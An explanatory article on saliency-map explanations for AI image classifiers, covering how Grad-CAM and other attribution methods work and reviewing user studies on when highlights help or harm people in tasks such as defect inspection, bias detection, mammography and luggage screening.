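# How saliency map explanations affect human performance on different visual tasks

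## What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

A saliency map is a picture that marks the areas of an image that most influenced the output of an AI image classifier. The classifier gives the image a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer", and its answer is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples. Nobody writes those rules down, so a person who receives the answer "tiger cat" cannot look up the reasons for it. Attribution methods, the algorithms that produce saliency maps, recover part of those reasons by calculating from the trained network how much each area of the image contributed to a score.

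Developers hoped that saliency maps would let people check whether a classifier had reached the right answer for the right reasons. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found gains, null effects and losses in performance, and the task was a main influence on the result. The studies appeared between 2016 and 2024, but 42.6% of them used a version of ResNet and 20.6% a version of VGG, two designs from the mid-2010s.

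### From a class score to a map

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) explains. For each pixel, the gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all these values, which form a map with the same dimensions as the image. This map is noisy. Later methods produce cleaner maps, but many came without any guarantee that their maps match the network's computation more closely.

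Other methods change the image instead of examining the inside of the network. If covering a patch lowers the network's score for "sheep", the patch mattered to that score. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong, 2017) used such changes to find the part of an image most responsible for a decision. *RISE* (2018) estimates the importance of every pixel from randomly sampled versions of the input, without access to the network's parameters or gradients. One of its maps showed that a ResNet had recognised only the white sheep in a photograph and had mistaken the black one for a cow.

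Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is the most common method in this literature, used by 57.4% of the studies in Müller's review. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). These networks pass an image through a series of layers, each with many small filters. A filter produces a feature channel, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. In late layers, the patterns are things like object parts. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to the most meaningful patterns and still show where they occur.

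The first step gives each channel a weight. Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$, let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average gradient of the score over all cells:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A large positive weight means that the score for the class rises when the channel becomes more active. The second step multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels up cell by cell, and replaces every negative sum with zero (the operation called ReLU):

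$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive values because they want the areas that support the class, and negative values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the target object. But the map then leaves out evidence against the class. It is also coarse. For VGG, it is a 14×14 grid that software enlarges to the size of the image by interpolation, so the soft edges of a Grad-CAM blob come from the enlargement and do not trace anything in the scene.

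### Where, but not what

A toy case shows what the second step throws away. Suppose the last layer has only two channels on a 2×2 grid, and the image shows a bird whose head fills the top left cell. Channel 1 responds to a red stripe and channel 2 to a black eye. The head has both, so the channels hold the same values:

$$A^1 = A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now take two classifiers. For the stripe classifier, the score for this species is twice the mean of channel 1. For the eye classifier, it is twice the mean of channel 2. Each cell makes up a quarter of a mean, so its gradient is 2/4 = 0.5, and the average over the four cells is 0.5 as well. The channel that a classifier does not use gets the weight 0. The two maps are:

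$$\text{stripe: } \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5A^1 + 0A^2) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{eye: } \mathrm{ReLU}(0A^1 + 0.5A^2) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two maps are identical, and both classifiers give a score of 1. But if the next bird has the eye but not the stripe, the stripe classifier's score falls to 0 while the eye classifier's stays at 1. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the first map. The weights from the first step contained the information needed to predict it, but adding the channels together removed that information.

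Saliency maps of real networks can mark the same region for different answers, even when those answers depend on different features. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show three faces that a network sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. All three maps mark the eye region. When the researchers separated the contributions of single channels, they found that the network relied on large irises for the first group, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for the second, and heavy wrinkles for the third. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map marked mainly the head, and the researchers note that such maps mark the head or upper body of almost any bird. The channel analysis identified a dotted texture, mostly on the torso, as the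 most relevant feature.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they give no reason to prefer one label to the other. How often this happens depends on the attribution method. Selvaraju and colleagues criticise older gradient methods for the same fault. In their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "cat" covers only the cat, which works because the two animals are in different places. When two classes differ in a detail of the same body part, their maps can highlight the same spot.

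A saliency map cannot mark properties that have no location, such as the overall colour of a picture, and people may then give colour too little weight. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps named legs, outline, tail and belly as important for the classifier much more often than participants without maps, who were more likely to mention colour and background.

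People also find it hard to judge from a saliency map how much one feature mattered relative to another. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested this with networks trained on photographs that had captions written into them, so a network could rely on the scene or the caption. Fifty people looked at maps from two attribution methods and judged whether the scene or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they felt very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is worse than the toy case would predict, because the caption and the scene were in different parts of the image. Perhaps people struggled to weigh a small bright area against a large faint one. The experiment covered only two methods on networks that are now old, so the exact figure may not apply to other methods or newer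 networks.

### Why a faithful map can still be useless

Researchers call a saliency map faithful if the areas it marks drive the classifier's output, but not every map is faithful. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most methods of the Grad-CAM type still assigned positive values to that part.

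This can happen because the formulas average each channel's gradients over the whole grid. Suppose the later layers use only the top row of the 2×2 grid, so that a channel's gradients are 1 in the top cells and 0 in the bottom ones. The average is 0.5. If the channel has the value 2 in both left-hand cells, the map shows a 1 in both, although the bottom cell had no influence on the score.

Even a faithful saliency map can fail to help the person who looks at it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the general reason, which is that an explanation must also be understandable. A printout of all the network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it. A saliency map is much simpler, but it shows only location. If the classifier separates two breeds by the shape of the ear, a faithful map marks the ear. This doesn't help someone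 who doesn't know whether to look for a pointed ear or a round one, and it adds nothing for someone who had already looked at the ear. Consistent with this, automated faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped the study's participants.

A saliency map that marks a crack can also help an inspector find it, even if the classifier didn't use that area.

### Displays, and other pictures with the same name

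An attribution method produces a grid of numbers that can be drawn in several ways. A heatmap colours the whole image by the values. A segment display shows only the most relevant part and hides the rest, as in Müller's example of a lighthouse photograph cut down to the top 5% of its area. An outline traces the border of such a part on the intact image. A box marks the part more crudely than an outline. Selvaraju and colleagues drew theirs by discarding all values below 15% of the map's maximum and framing the largest connected area that remained, so the box leaves out any separate relevant area. Boxes have a practical advantage for small targets because they leave the target uncovered.

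Both cut-offs are relative to the individual image. Some area is always in the top 5%, so such a mark appears even when the evidence for the class is weak.

Vision science uses the term "saliency map" for different things, as *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2026) points out. One is a map of bottom-up salience, which predicts which regions will attract people's eyes. Early models computed it from colour, intensity, orientation and contrast, without reference to any classifier's answer. Another is the gaze heatmap, which summarises where people looked. An eye tracker records the points where the gaze rested, and software blurs each point, often by 1 or 2 degrees of visual angle, and adds them up. A gaze heatmap and a Grad-CAM heatmap can look exactly alike. In a photo of a bird, a bright flower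 beside it may score high on bottom-up salience while people look at the bird's head and the classifier depends on the branch. Some user studies show participants one of these other maps as a comparison, so it helps to check which kind of map the term refers to in a given study.

### Two kinds of task and five outcomes

Müller sorts the tasks in user studies by what the person has to judge. In an image-focused task, the person decides something about the image, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour. In an AI-focused task, the person judges or predicts what the AI does, such as which of two fox species it will name for a new photograph. The same image can have different correct answers in the two tasks. If the AI mistakes a red fox for a kit fox, the correct answer is "red fox" in the image-focused task and "kit fox" in the AI-focused one. Of the 68 studies, 54.4% set AI-focused tasks, 39.7%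 set image-focused tasks, and the rest set both.

For image-focused tasks where a target is either present or absent, it also matters whether the AI and the highlight were right on each image. Here, a highlight is any visible mark on an image area, whether an attribution method computed it or an experimenter placed it. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, distinguish five outcomes. Their participants inspected pictures of chocolate moulds, each with 81 bars, for a single small fault. Before each picture they read the AI advice, "faulty" or "okay", and in half of the AI-supported trials a red box then marked the supposed fault.

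| Outcome | Fault in the image | AI advice | Highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Present | "Faulty" | On the fault |
| Misplaced highlight | Present | "Faulty" | On an intact area |
| Miss | Present | "Okay" | None |
| False alarm | Absent | "Faulty" | On an intact area |
| Correct rejection | Absent | "Okay" | None |

The experimenters simulated the AI by writing the advice and placing the boxes by hand, because a real classifier and attribution method would not have produced the five outcomes in controlled numbers. The terms describe only the AI's result. Müller and colleagues call it an omission error when a person overlooks a fault and a commission error when a person reports a fault that is not there.

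The misplaced highlight is the least obvious of the five, because the AI advice is correct. The classifier may have found the real fault while the attribution method marked another area. This is a realistic worry, since different methods can produce strikingly different maps for the same classifier. Alternatively, the classifier may have happened to be right on the basis of an irrelevant area, which the map faithfully shows. Either way, the inspector sees a box around an intact bar. This problem cannot arise in trials without boxes, where the inspector just receives correct advice that the mould is faulty.

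## Checking whether a task needs what a saliency map shows

The same highlight can help with one task but not another, even when both tasks use the same pictures. The red box in the chocolate-mould experiment shows the inspector where to look. This helps someone who has to find one small fault among 81 bars, but not someone who already sees the fault and has to judge how serious it is.

According to Elisha, Cohen and colleagues in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, there is no consensus on the purpose of saliency maps or on which user questions they should answer. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes heatmaps as a way to locate elements in detection tasks and to check, in classification tasks, whether the AI relied on relevant regions. Experiments can test whether people perform better with a map in either case.

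### What the 68 studies add up to

Müller searched the literature in February 2024 and found 68 suitable user studies in 52 publications. The journal version came out in 2025 but covers nothing newer than the search. Each study had to show people saliency maps that a real attribution method had computed from a real network. It also had to measure performance, such as accuracy or solution time. Ratings of trust or satisfaction did not count. Müller excluded studies that used simulated AI, including the chocolate-mould experiment.

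The review included studies regardless of quality, and only 52.9% of them reported any statistical analysis of their performance data. At least 61.8% tested laypeople, and 69.1% used images from general collections such as ImageNet, which laypeople classify easily. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who needed little help identifying what the images showed.

Müller coded each study on 70 variables, including the network, the attribution method, the participants, the instruction, the task demand and the outcome. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with a condition without an explanation. Benefits appeared in 26 of these (55.3%), null effects in 33 (70.2%) and harmful effects in 14 (29.8%).

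The shares add up to 155.3% because one study can count in several categories, so the 47 studies account for 73 entries. For example, Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on the same task, and three improved performance while three did not. Müller's table lists this experiment under both benefits and null effects.

These percentages count outcomes without measuring their size, so a gain of 20 points and a gain of 2 points both count as one benefit. A study that finds a general benefit but a drop in performance in one condition adds one entry to each category. The shares also partly reflect how much the researchers varied, because a study that tests many conditions has more chances to record a benefit, a drop and a null effect. For this reason, 55.3% is not the chance that a map will help in a new project. The null effects are hard to interpret because a small study can miss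 a real difference. Müller warns against reading much into the totals and instead asks which circumstances go with which outcome.

Within single studies, the attribution method seemed to matter most, changing the results in 52.9% of them. But 79.4% of the studies varied the method, while hardly any gave people more than one task. Any influence of the task can therefore only be seen by comparing studies, which also differ in their images, networks and participants.

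### One instruction, three demands

Müller recorded the instruction (what participants had to do) separately from the task demand (what they had to work out to do it well). The instruction was a poor predictor of whether saliency maps helped. When people had to predict the AI's answer, saliency maps did not help in two publications and worsened performance in another. No publication using this instruction reported a consistent benefit, and in several the effect depended on factors such as whether the AI was right.

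Grouping studies by what people had to work out separated the results better than grouping them by instruction. To predict the AI's answers, a person may have to discover that the AI relies on the background, learn which detail it uses to separate two species, or work out why it confuses them. Conversely, researchers have studied whether people can detect biases, such as reliance on the background, by asking them to predict the AI's answers, report whether it relied on an artefact, or say how strongly they would recommend the AI. Müller found the most consistent evidence that saliency maps help when people have to detect such biases, and this held across all these instructions.

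Colin and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. In three online experiments, participants studied five images with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They went through this cycle three times. One group saw the five study images without maps. Six groups saw them with maps from one attribution method each, and a control group saw maps of bottom-up salience, which don't depend on the classifier.

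Participants saw no maps during the test, so a map could not raise their scores merely by revealing the classifier's answer. The score was the percentage of test images for which a participant correctly predicted that answer. Participants could still look at the five study images during the test, so they did not have to rely on memory. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions or a check that used a repeated image. This left 242, 240 and 241 people in the three experiments, or about 30 per group.

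The demands differed as follows:

- *Husky or wolf.* The classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. People had to notice that the animal did not decide the answer. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so someone who simply named the right animal would score 50%.
- *Leaves.* The classifier separated leaves of the birch family from leaves of the spindle family. The researchers chose two families that people cannot tell apart by shape, so participants had to discover a finer feature, such as the veins or the margin.
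- *Foxes.* The classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and half of its answers in the experiment were wrong. People had to work out what made it choose one species or the other.

The table gives the mean score over the three tests as a percentage. A dagger marks a method that was significantly better than no map.

| Shown with the study images | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
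| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Bottom-up salience | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8† | 60.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4† | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0† | 85.0† | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9† | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5† | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are variants of the simple gradient map, while Occlusion covers patches of the image. Grad-CAM raised scores by about 21 points on the task of spotting reliance on the background. On the leaf task, the best methods added about 10 points. On the fox task, no method helped, and most groups with maps scored slightly lower than the group without them, though the differences between groups were not significant. Maps of bottom-up salience brought no clear gain on any task, so the benefits did not come from colourful pictures making people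 pay more attention.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the task. Grad-CAM and Occlusion produce coarse maps, which suited a large area of snow. The simple gradient map was among the weakest methods for snow but among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the gradient map breaks a large area into scattered specks, while a coarse map cannot single out a vein. The leaf results support this only weakly, because Integrated Gradients (83.4%) and Grad-CAM (82.6%) were less than one point apart, even though only Integrated Gradients was significantly better than no map.

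Colin and colleagues argue that the maps failed for the foxes because the decisive areas of the two species look too much alike, so knowing where they are does not help. To check this, they cut out the image patches that each method marked as most important and used an automated measure of how similar the patches of the two classes look to people. The similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across methods and image sets, maps helped less as similarity rose.

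The researchers suggest that maps may stop helping above some level of similarity, but their own leaf data are evidence against a fixed limit. For the leaves, the patches from Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, higher than any value for the foxes, and that method still improved performance.

Another possible reason for the fox result is that the classifier's mistakes followed no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, with or without help. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) added information about what the classifier had recognised in the marked areas, but according to Müller this did not help people understand why the classifier confused similar classes either. It should have helped if the lack of such information were the whole problem. The three experiments also used different images and at least two different networks from the mid-2010s, InceptionV1 for the huskies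 and ResNet50 for the foxes. They therefore show that the same instruction can go with very different effects, but not that the tasks' different demands caused those effects.

### Four questions to ask of a task

Müller concludes that saliency maps are most promising when people need to know where a feature is, the feature looks clearly different between the classes, and people would struggle to find it by themselves. Together with the problem of misplaced highlights, this gives four questions that a reader can ask of any task before choosing a map or planning a study:

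1. Does success depend on a feature in a particular place?
2. Is the viewer unlikely to know that place already?
3. Is the answer plain once the viewer looks there?
4. Is the highlight in the right place?

A map is likely to help if the answer to all four is yes.

Fewer tasks than one might expect depend on a particular place in the image. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) showed people only the image segments that an attribution method had selected. People could easily name the class when a single object defined it, but found this harder when the class depended on the relations between objects or on the whole scene, because no single segment contains that information.

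The usefulness of a saliency map depends as much on what the viewer knows as on what is in the picture. A botanist who always checks the leaf margin first gains nothing from a highlight on it, while a beginner may learn where to look. Experience can also make a highlight more useful. A radiologist may recognise a fracture as soon as a highlight draws attention to it, whereas a layperson would see a grey line. Answering the second and third questions for a type of image therefore requires saying who will look at it.

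The right place for a highlight depends on the kind of task. In an image-focused task, it should mark the target or the feature that separates the classes. In an AI-focused task, it should mark the area that drove the classifier's answer. A highlight on the snow behind a husky is in the right place for checking whether the classifier is biased, but not for identifying the animal.

The highlight need not be right every time, but a few bad ones can cancel many good ones. Suppose that a correct highlight raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and a misplaced one lowers it by 30. If a share $p$ of the highlights is correct, the average change in points is:

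$$10p - 30(1-p) = 40p - 30$$

The average benefit is positive only if more than 75% of the highlights are correct. The numbers are invented, but they show why we cannot judge an average benefit from the good cases alone.

Applied to four tasks, the questions give these predictions:

| Task | Particular place? | Place unknown to the viewer? | Answer plain once there? | Highlight in the right place? | Predicted effect |
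|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault in a product | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the fault is visible | Varies from image to image | Help if correct, harm if misplaced |
| Learning two leaf types | Yes, such as veins or margin | Yes, for beginners | Yes, if the difference is visible | Needed on the training images | Help on later tests |
| Naming an everyday object | Usually | No | Yes | Makes little difference | None |
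| Estimating age from a face | Partly, such as wrinkles | No | No, wrinkles do not give a number | Makes little difference | None |

The tasks in the last two rows fail the check for different reasons. People can name a chair without help, so the map adds nothing. Estimating an exact age is hard because people have to turn what they see into a number, and the map doesn't show them how to do that.

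These rows imply that bad maps should do a lot of damage only when people need a location, and the published results agree. Müller reports that Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found no benefit from saliency maps when people checked the labels of everyday objects, and that Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found none for age estimation, where even distorted maps made no difference. In the chocolate-mould experiment, however, people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation.

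### Making predictions that can fail

A match between map and task that someone identifies after seeing the results could fit almost any outcome. If a saliency map helped, one can usually find some sense in which the task required a location, and if it didn't, one can say that the task was difficult mainly for another reason. Müller inferred the tasks' demands from published descriptions of the studies and admits that this is open to interpretation and error.

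When coding the studies, Müller placed an image classification task under "interpreting the relevance of features" whenever no more specific demand seemed to apply, so this category consists partly of tasks that fit nowhere else. The difference between image-focused and AI-focused tasks is also slight. Müller compares a study in which people decided whether an image segment matched a word with one in which they accepted or rejected an AI's answer for an image. The two tasks have the same structure, but the first counts as image-focused and the second as AI-focused.

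The 68 studies also contain no good test of the prediction that seems safest, that highlights help people find targets. Müller had to exclude several target detection studies because they compared people who had both AI advice and saliency maps with people who had neither, so it was unclear whether the advice or the maps had helped. Support for the prediction comes from older research on inspection tasks, which used visual cues that did not come from attribution methods.

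Some results fit the account badly. A saliency map should be close to ideal for tasks that require people to understand which image features influence the AI. Müller discusses seven publications that used such tasks, five of them on visual question answering, in which an AI answers questions about a picture. The maps helped consistently in two, had mixed effects in four and made no difference in one. Bias detection also has an exception. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, people's judgements about captions and scenes were close to chance. The difficulty of weighing two areas against each other may explain this result, but this explanation comes after the fact.

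Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down, before collecting data, what the task demands, what effect they expect the map to have, and what result would count against that prediction. They can also measure part of the demand in advance by asking a separate group, without maps, to mark the area of the image they would use. If nearly everyone marks the right area, the map can add little. Researchers can show another group only the right area, cropped from the image. If these people still can't answer, the task is hard for some reason other than finding where to look.

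Müller recommends comparing tasks that look similar but have different demands. For example, two groups could see the same photographs of leaves, some with a tiny insect hole, and the same highlights, which mark the hole if there is one. One group decides whether there is a hole, and the other decides whether the leaf as a whole is darker than a reference colour. The four questions imply that the highlights will improve performance only in the search for holes, and that moving them to the wrong place will do harm only there. It would be evidence against the account if the highlights also improved colour judgements, or if they didn't help people find holes that they often missed without help. Different images or networks could not explain the result, whereas they might explain the results of the experiments with huskies, leaves and foxes.

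### Does the explanation let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues instead that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify whether the AI's answer is correct. Its main example is a maze, where the AI states whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust this answer or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

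Fok and Weld compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take a very long time, but anyone can check one by going through the connections. The maze, however, is easy to check only if the highlighted path is valid. If the path crosses a wall, another path may still exist.

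A person who can check answers benefits even from an AI that is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time. If explanations let the person recognise every correct AI answer, they can accept those and solve the remaining 90% of cases alone. Their expected accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, slightly better than without the AI.

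Most explanations do not work like this, because they describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, the words that influenced a verdict on a film review can all be positive although the review as a whole is negative. Fok and Weld call such cases plausible but wrong. An answer can also be right for the wrong reason, and a person who sees the bad reason, for example in a misplaced highlight, may reject the correct answer. Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant for a single decision, as long as the explanation helps people check the result.

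As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies with texts, tables and images. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three people did equally well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but it has the same weakness as Müller's coding, because Fok and Weld decided what counted as verifiable when they already knew the studies' results. Only two of the 29 results concern saliency maps alone or with prototypes, and both involve image classification. The maze is the closest task in the list to visual search.

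The two accounts often lead to the same conclusion. A highlight on a face does not help anyone check whether the person is 43, and nobody needs a map to check that an image shows a chair. But Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases in which the AI gives an answer, which excludes debugging and learning. In the leaf experiment, people did better on test images for which they had neither an answer to check nor a map. The four questions predict this gain, which is outside the scope of the verification account.

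They also measure success differently. Suppose an inspector is right in 80% of cases alone, 85% with AI advice and 90% with advice and highlights, while the AI alone is right in 93%. The highlights improve the inspector's accuracy by five percentage points, but Fok and Weld would not count this as a success, because they look for teams that outperform both the person and the AI. Someone deciding whether to add highlights to an existing system needs to compare 85% with 90%, but the decision whether to employ an inspector at all also depends on the AI's 93%.

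The accounts make opposite predictions for some false alarms. Suppose the AI calls an intact chocolate mould faulty. To refute this, the inspector has to check all 81 bars without a box, but only one bar with a box. If highlights work by letting people check the AI's answer, the box should therefore reduce commission errors. According to the four questions, the box should not help because there is no fault for it to mark, and it may even lead the inspector to see a fault that is not there.

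But the box may also be misplaced, marking an intact bar when the real fault is elsewhere in the mould. The inspector cannot tell this from a false alarm without searching further. Someone who takes the intact bar as proof that the AI is wrong will dismiss false alarms quickly but overlook faults whenever the highlight is misplaced. Fewer commission errors on false alarms and more omission errors with misplaced highlights would therefore suggest that people use the box to check the AI's answer.

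Müller's review supports the four questions on this point, since saliency maps helped in image-focused tasks only when the AI was correct. But that finding rests on few studies, and false alarms from real classifiers are harder to dismiss than those in the chocolate mould case. Real classifiers often raise a false alarm because something in the image resembles the target, so looking at the highlighted area may not show whether the target is there.

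## Finding a target or a decisive location

In visual search, a person looks for something without knowing where it is. Warden (2023) gives the examples of radiologists looking for tumours in scans, quality inspectors looking for flaws in products, and pilots scanning the view ahead for anything they might hit. If the target does not stand out, the person has to search the scene piece by piece. Highlighting the target can replace most of this work with a single look.

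With the chocolate moulds, for example, someone who checks the 81 bars one at a time in random order looks at 41 on average to find a fault, and at all 81 to be sure there is none. But in one experiment, people took about 3.7 seconds to pass an intact mould. The eyes move only three or four times a second, so people must have taken in five to seven bars with each look. People miss small faults when they search this quickly, so a highlight can help them find more faults as well as search faster.

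A misplaced highlight can have the opposite effect if the person looks there and then stops searching.

### Cues that mark a target

Psychologists studied such highlights, which they call visual cues, long before attribution methods existed. Müller and colleagues summarize about three decades of this research as showing that accurate cues greatly improve performance and inaccurate ones greatly impair it. Some of these studies also tested systems that indicate only that a picture contains a target, as AI advice does.

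*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) compared two kinds of automated aid in a luggage-screening task. Some participants saw a green circle around the potential target, while others saw a green border around the whole image when the system judged that it contained a target. Each aid came in a more reliable and a less reliable version, and a control group had no aid. Participants relied on the circle more sensibly than on the border. They also performed better when the circle was more reliable, but the border's reliability made little difference to their performance.

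A border shows a screener that there is something to find but does not shorten the search. According to Müller and colleagues, people who receive such advice often still do their own search and then contradict the system even when it is right.

When Goh then took the aids away, people who had used one did better than the control group, and the advantage was greatest for those who had used the more reliable circle. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle had spent more time inspecting the targets than people with the border, which may have helped them recognise targets later.

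At airports, explosives detection systems mark suspicious areas in X-ray images of cabin bags. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, concluded that wide use of these systems would increase the detection of explosives. According to Müller and colleagues' summary of this and a related study, the marks helped most when screeners did badly without them, that is, when the explosives were hard to tell from harmless objects or the screeners had little experience.

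### Targets outside the highlight

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens studied how cueing some targets affects the detection of uncued ones. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned air vehicle and searched for camouflaged targets in the terrain. Some targets had cues, which were either 100% or 75% reliable. The cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling.

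Even correct cues can lead people to miss other targets. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), people were more likely to detect an unexpected target that appeared with a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. Someone who has learned that the cues are always right has less reason to keep looking.

Even a correct highlight can lead people to miss other targets in the same picture. Müller and colleagues mention another chocolate experiment in which some moulds had several faults and the highlights marked only some of them. A small group of participants stopped looking for further faults after seeing a highlighted one. This may not matter if a single fault is enough to discard the mould, but it matters if the inspector has to count the faults or find the worst one.

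*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined errors by a real detection tool. The tool placed prompts on areas of breast X-rays that might show cancer. In an earlier trial with 50 practitioners and 180 cases, the prompts had no significant overall effect on how many cancers the practitioners caught or how many healthy cases they cleared. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, too few to show how people react to its errors.

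Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer. Twenty practitioners read the set with prompts and decided whether each woman should come back for further tests. Their results were so poor that the researchers asked 19 other practitioners to read the same cases without prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on the 30 cancers.

| What the software had marked | With prompts | Without prompts |
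|---|---|---|
| The cancer (10 cases) | 81 | 90 |
| Only other areas (11 cases) | 53 | 66 |
| Nothing (9 cases) | 21 | 46 |

The differences in the last two rows were significant, but the one in the first row was not. All 20 readers with prompts missed two of the unmarked cancers. Without prompts, six readers caught one of these and four caught the other. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. The two significant differences remained when these six were excluded. Readers with prompts caught 55% of the wrongly marked cancers, against 67% without prompts, and 33% of the unmarked ones, against 54% without.

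However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with prompts also did worse by 9 points on the correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped, and they cleared slightly more of the healthy cases (90% against 86%). We would expect both differences if that group called fewer women back in general. If we treat the 9 points as a general difference between the groups, the misplaced prompts lowered detection by only 4 points (13 − 9) and the missing prompts by 16 (25 − 9). The subtraction is crude, and both effects shrink further if the correct prompts helped at all, but it suggests that the missing prompts did more harm here than the misplaced ones.

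An image without any prompt would have looked safe to readers in the prompted group, because the software placed about two prompts on an average case and they all knew from the earlier trial that it caught most cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon, while others saw something suspicious but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Readers were told to study the films before looking at the prompts, but the missing prompts still influenced them.

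Luggage screening provides clearer evidence about misplaced highlights. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz et al., 2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Goh and two colleagues had students search greyscale X-ray images for knives. Correct highlights helped the students, but when a highlight marked something else, the students missed most of the knives.

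Huegli and colleagues then tested 112 professional airport screeners, 99 of whom they included in the analysis. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in realistic X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds for each bag. A simulated system put red frames around possible explosives and marked 48 of the 64 bombs correctly. It also placed 32 wrong frames. The researchers assigned each screener at random to one of these conditions:

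- All 32 wrong frames appeared on bags without a prohibited article.
- All 32 appeared on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image.
- Half of them appeared on each of these kinds of bag.

Screeners missed more knives when the system produced misplaced frames. Huegli and colleagues had expected this for knives because they are harder to find than guns. The system was meant to find only explosives, so its frames did not indicate whether a knife was present, and screeners had no good reason to stop looking for one after dismissing a frame.

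Before the experiment, the researchers warned these screeners that a frame could mark a harmless area while a gun or knife was elsewhere in the bag. The screeners then completed 66 practice trials with feedback. The warning and practice were not enough to remove the effect. Huegli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had also suggested that airports consider the second option. Sending bags straight to a second inspection avoids the harm from misplaced highlights because nobody has to decide from the highlighted image whether to clear the bag.

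### Why the most helpful highlights carry the most risk

People who look at a highlight first and search little elsewhere save time when the highlight is right, but the same behaviour makes them miss the target when it is wrong. Anything that makes people rely more on highlights should therefore increase both effects.

When Yeh and Wickens made the cues less reliable, people benefited less from them but also showed less attentional tunnelling. People relied more on reliable cues when the images were more realistic. Müller and colleagues report that Maltz and Shinar (2003) studied searches for camouflaged targets in natural terrain and found that reliable cues led to more wrong decisions on the few occasions when a cue was wrong.

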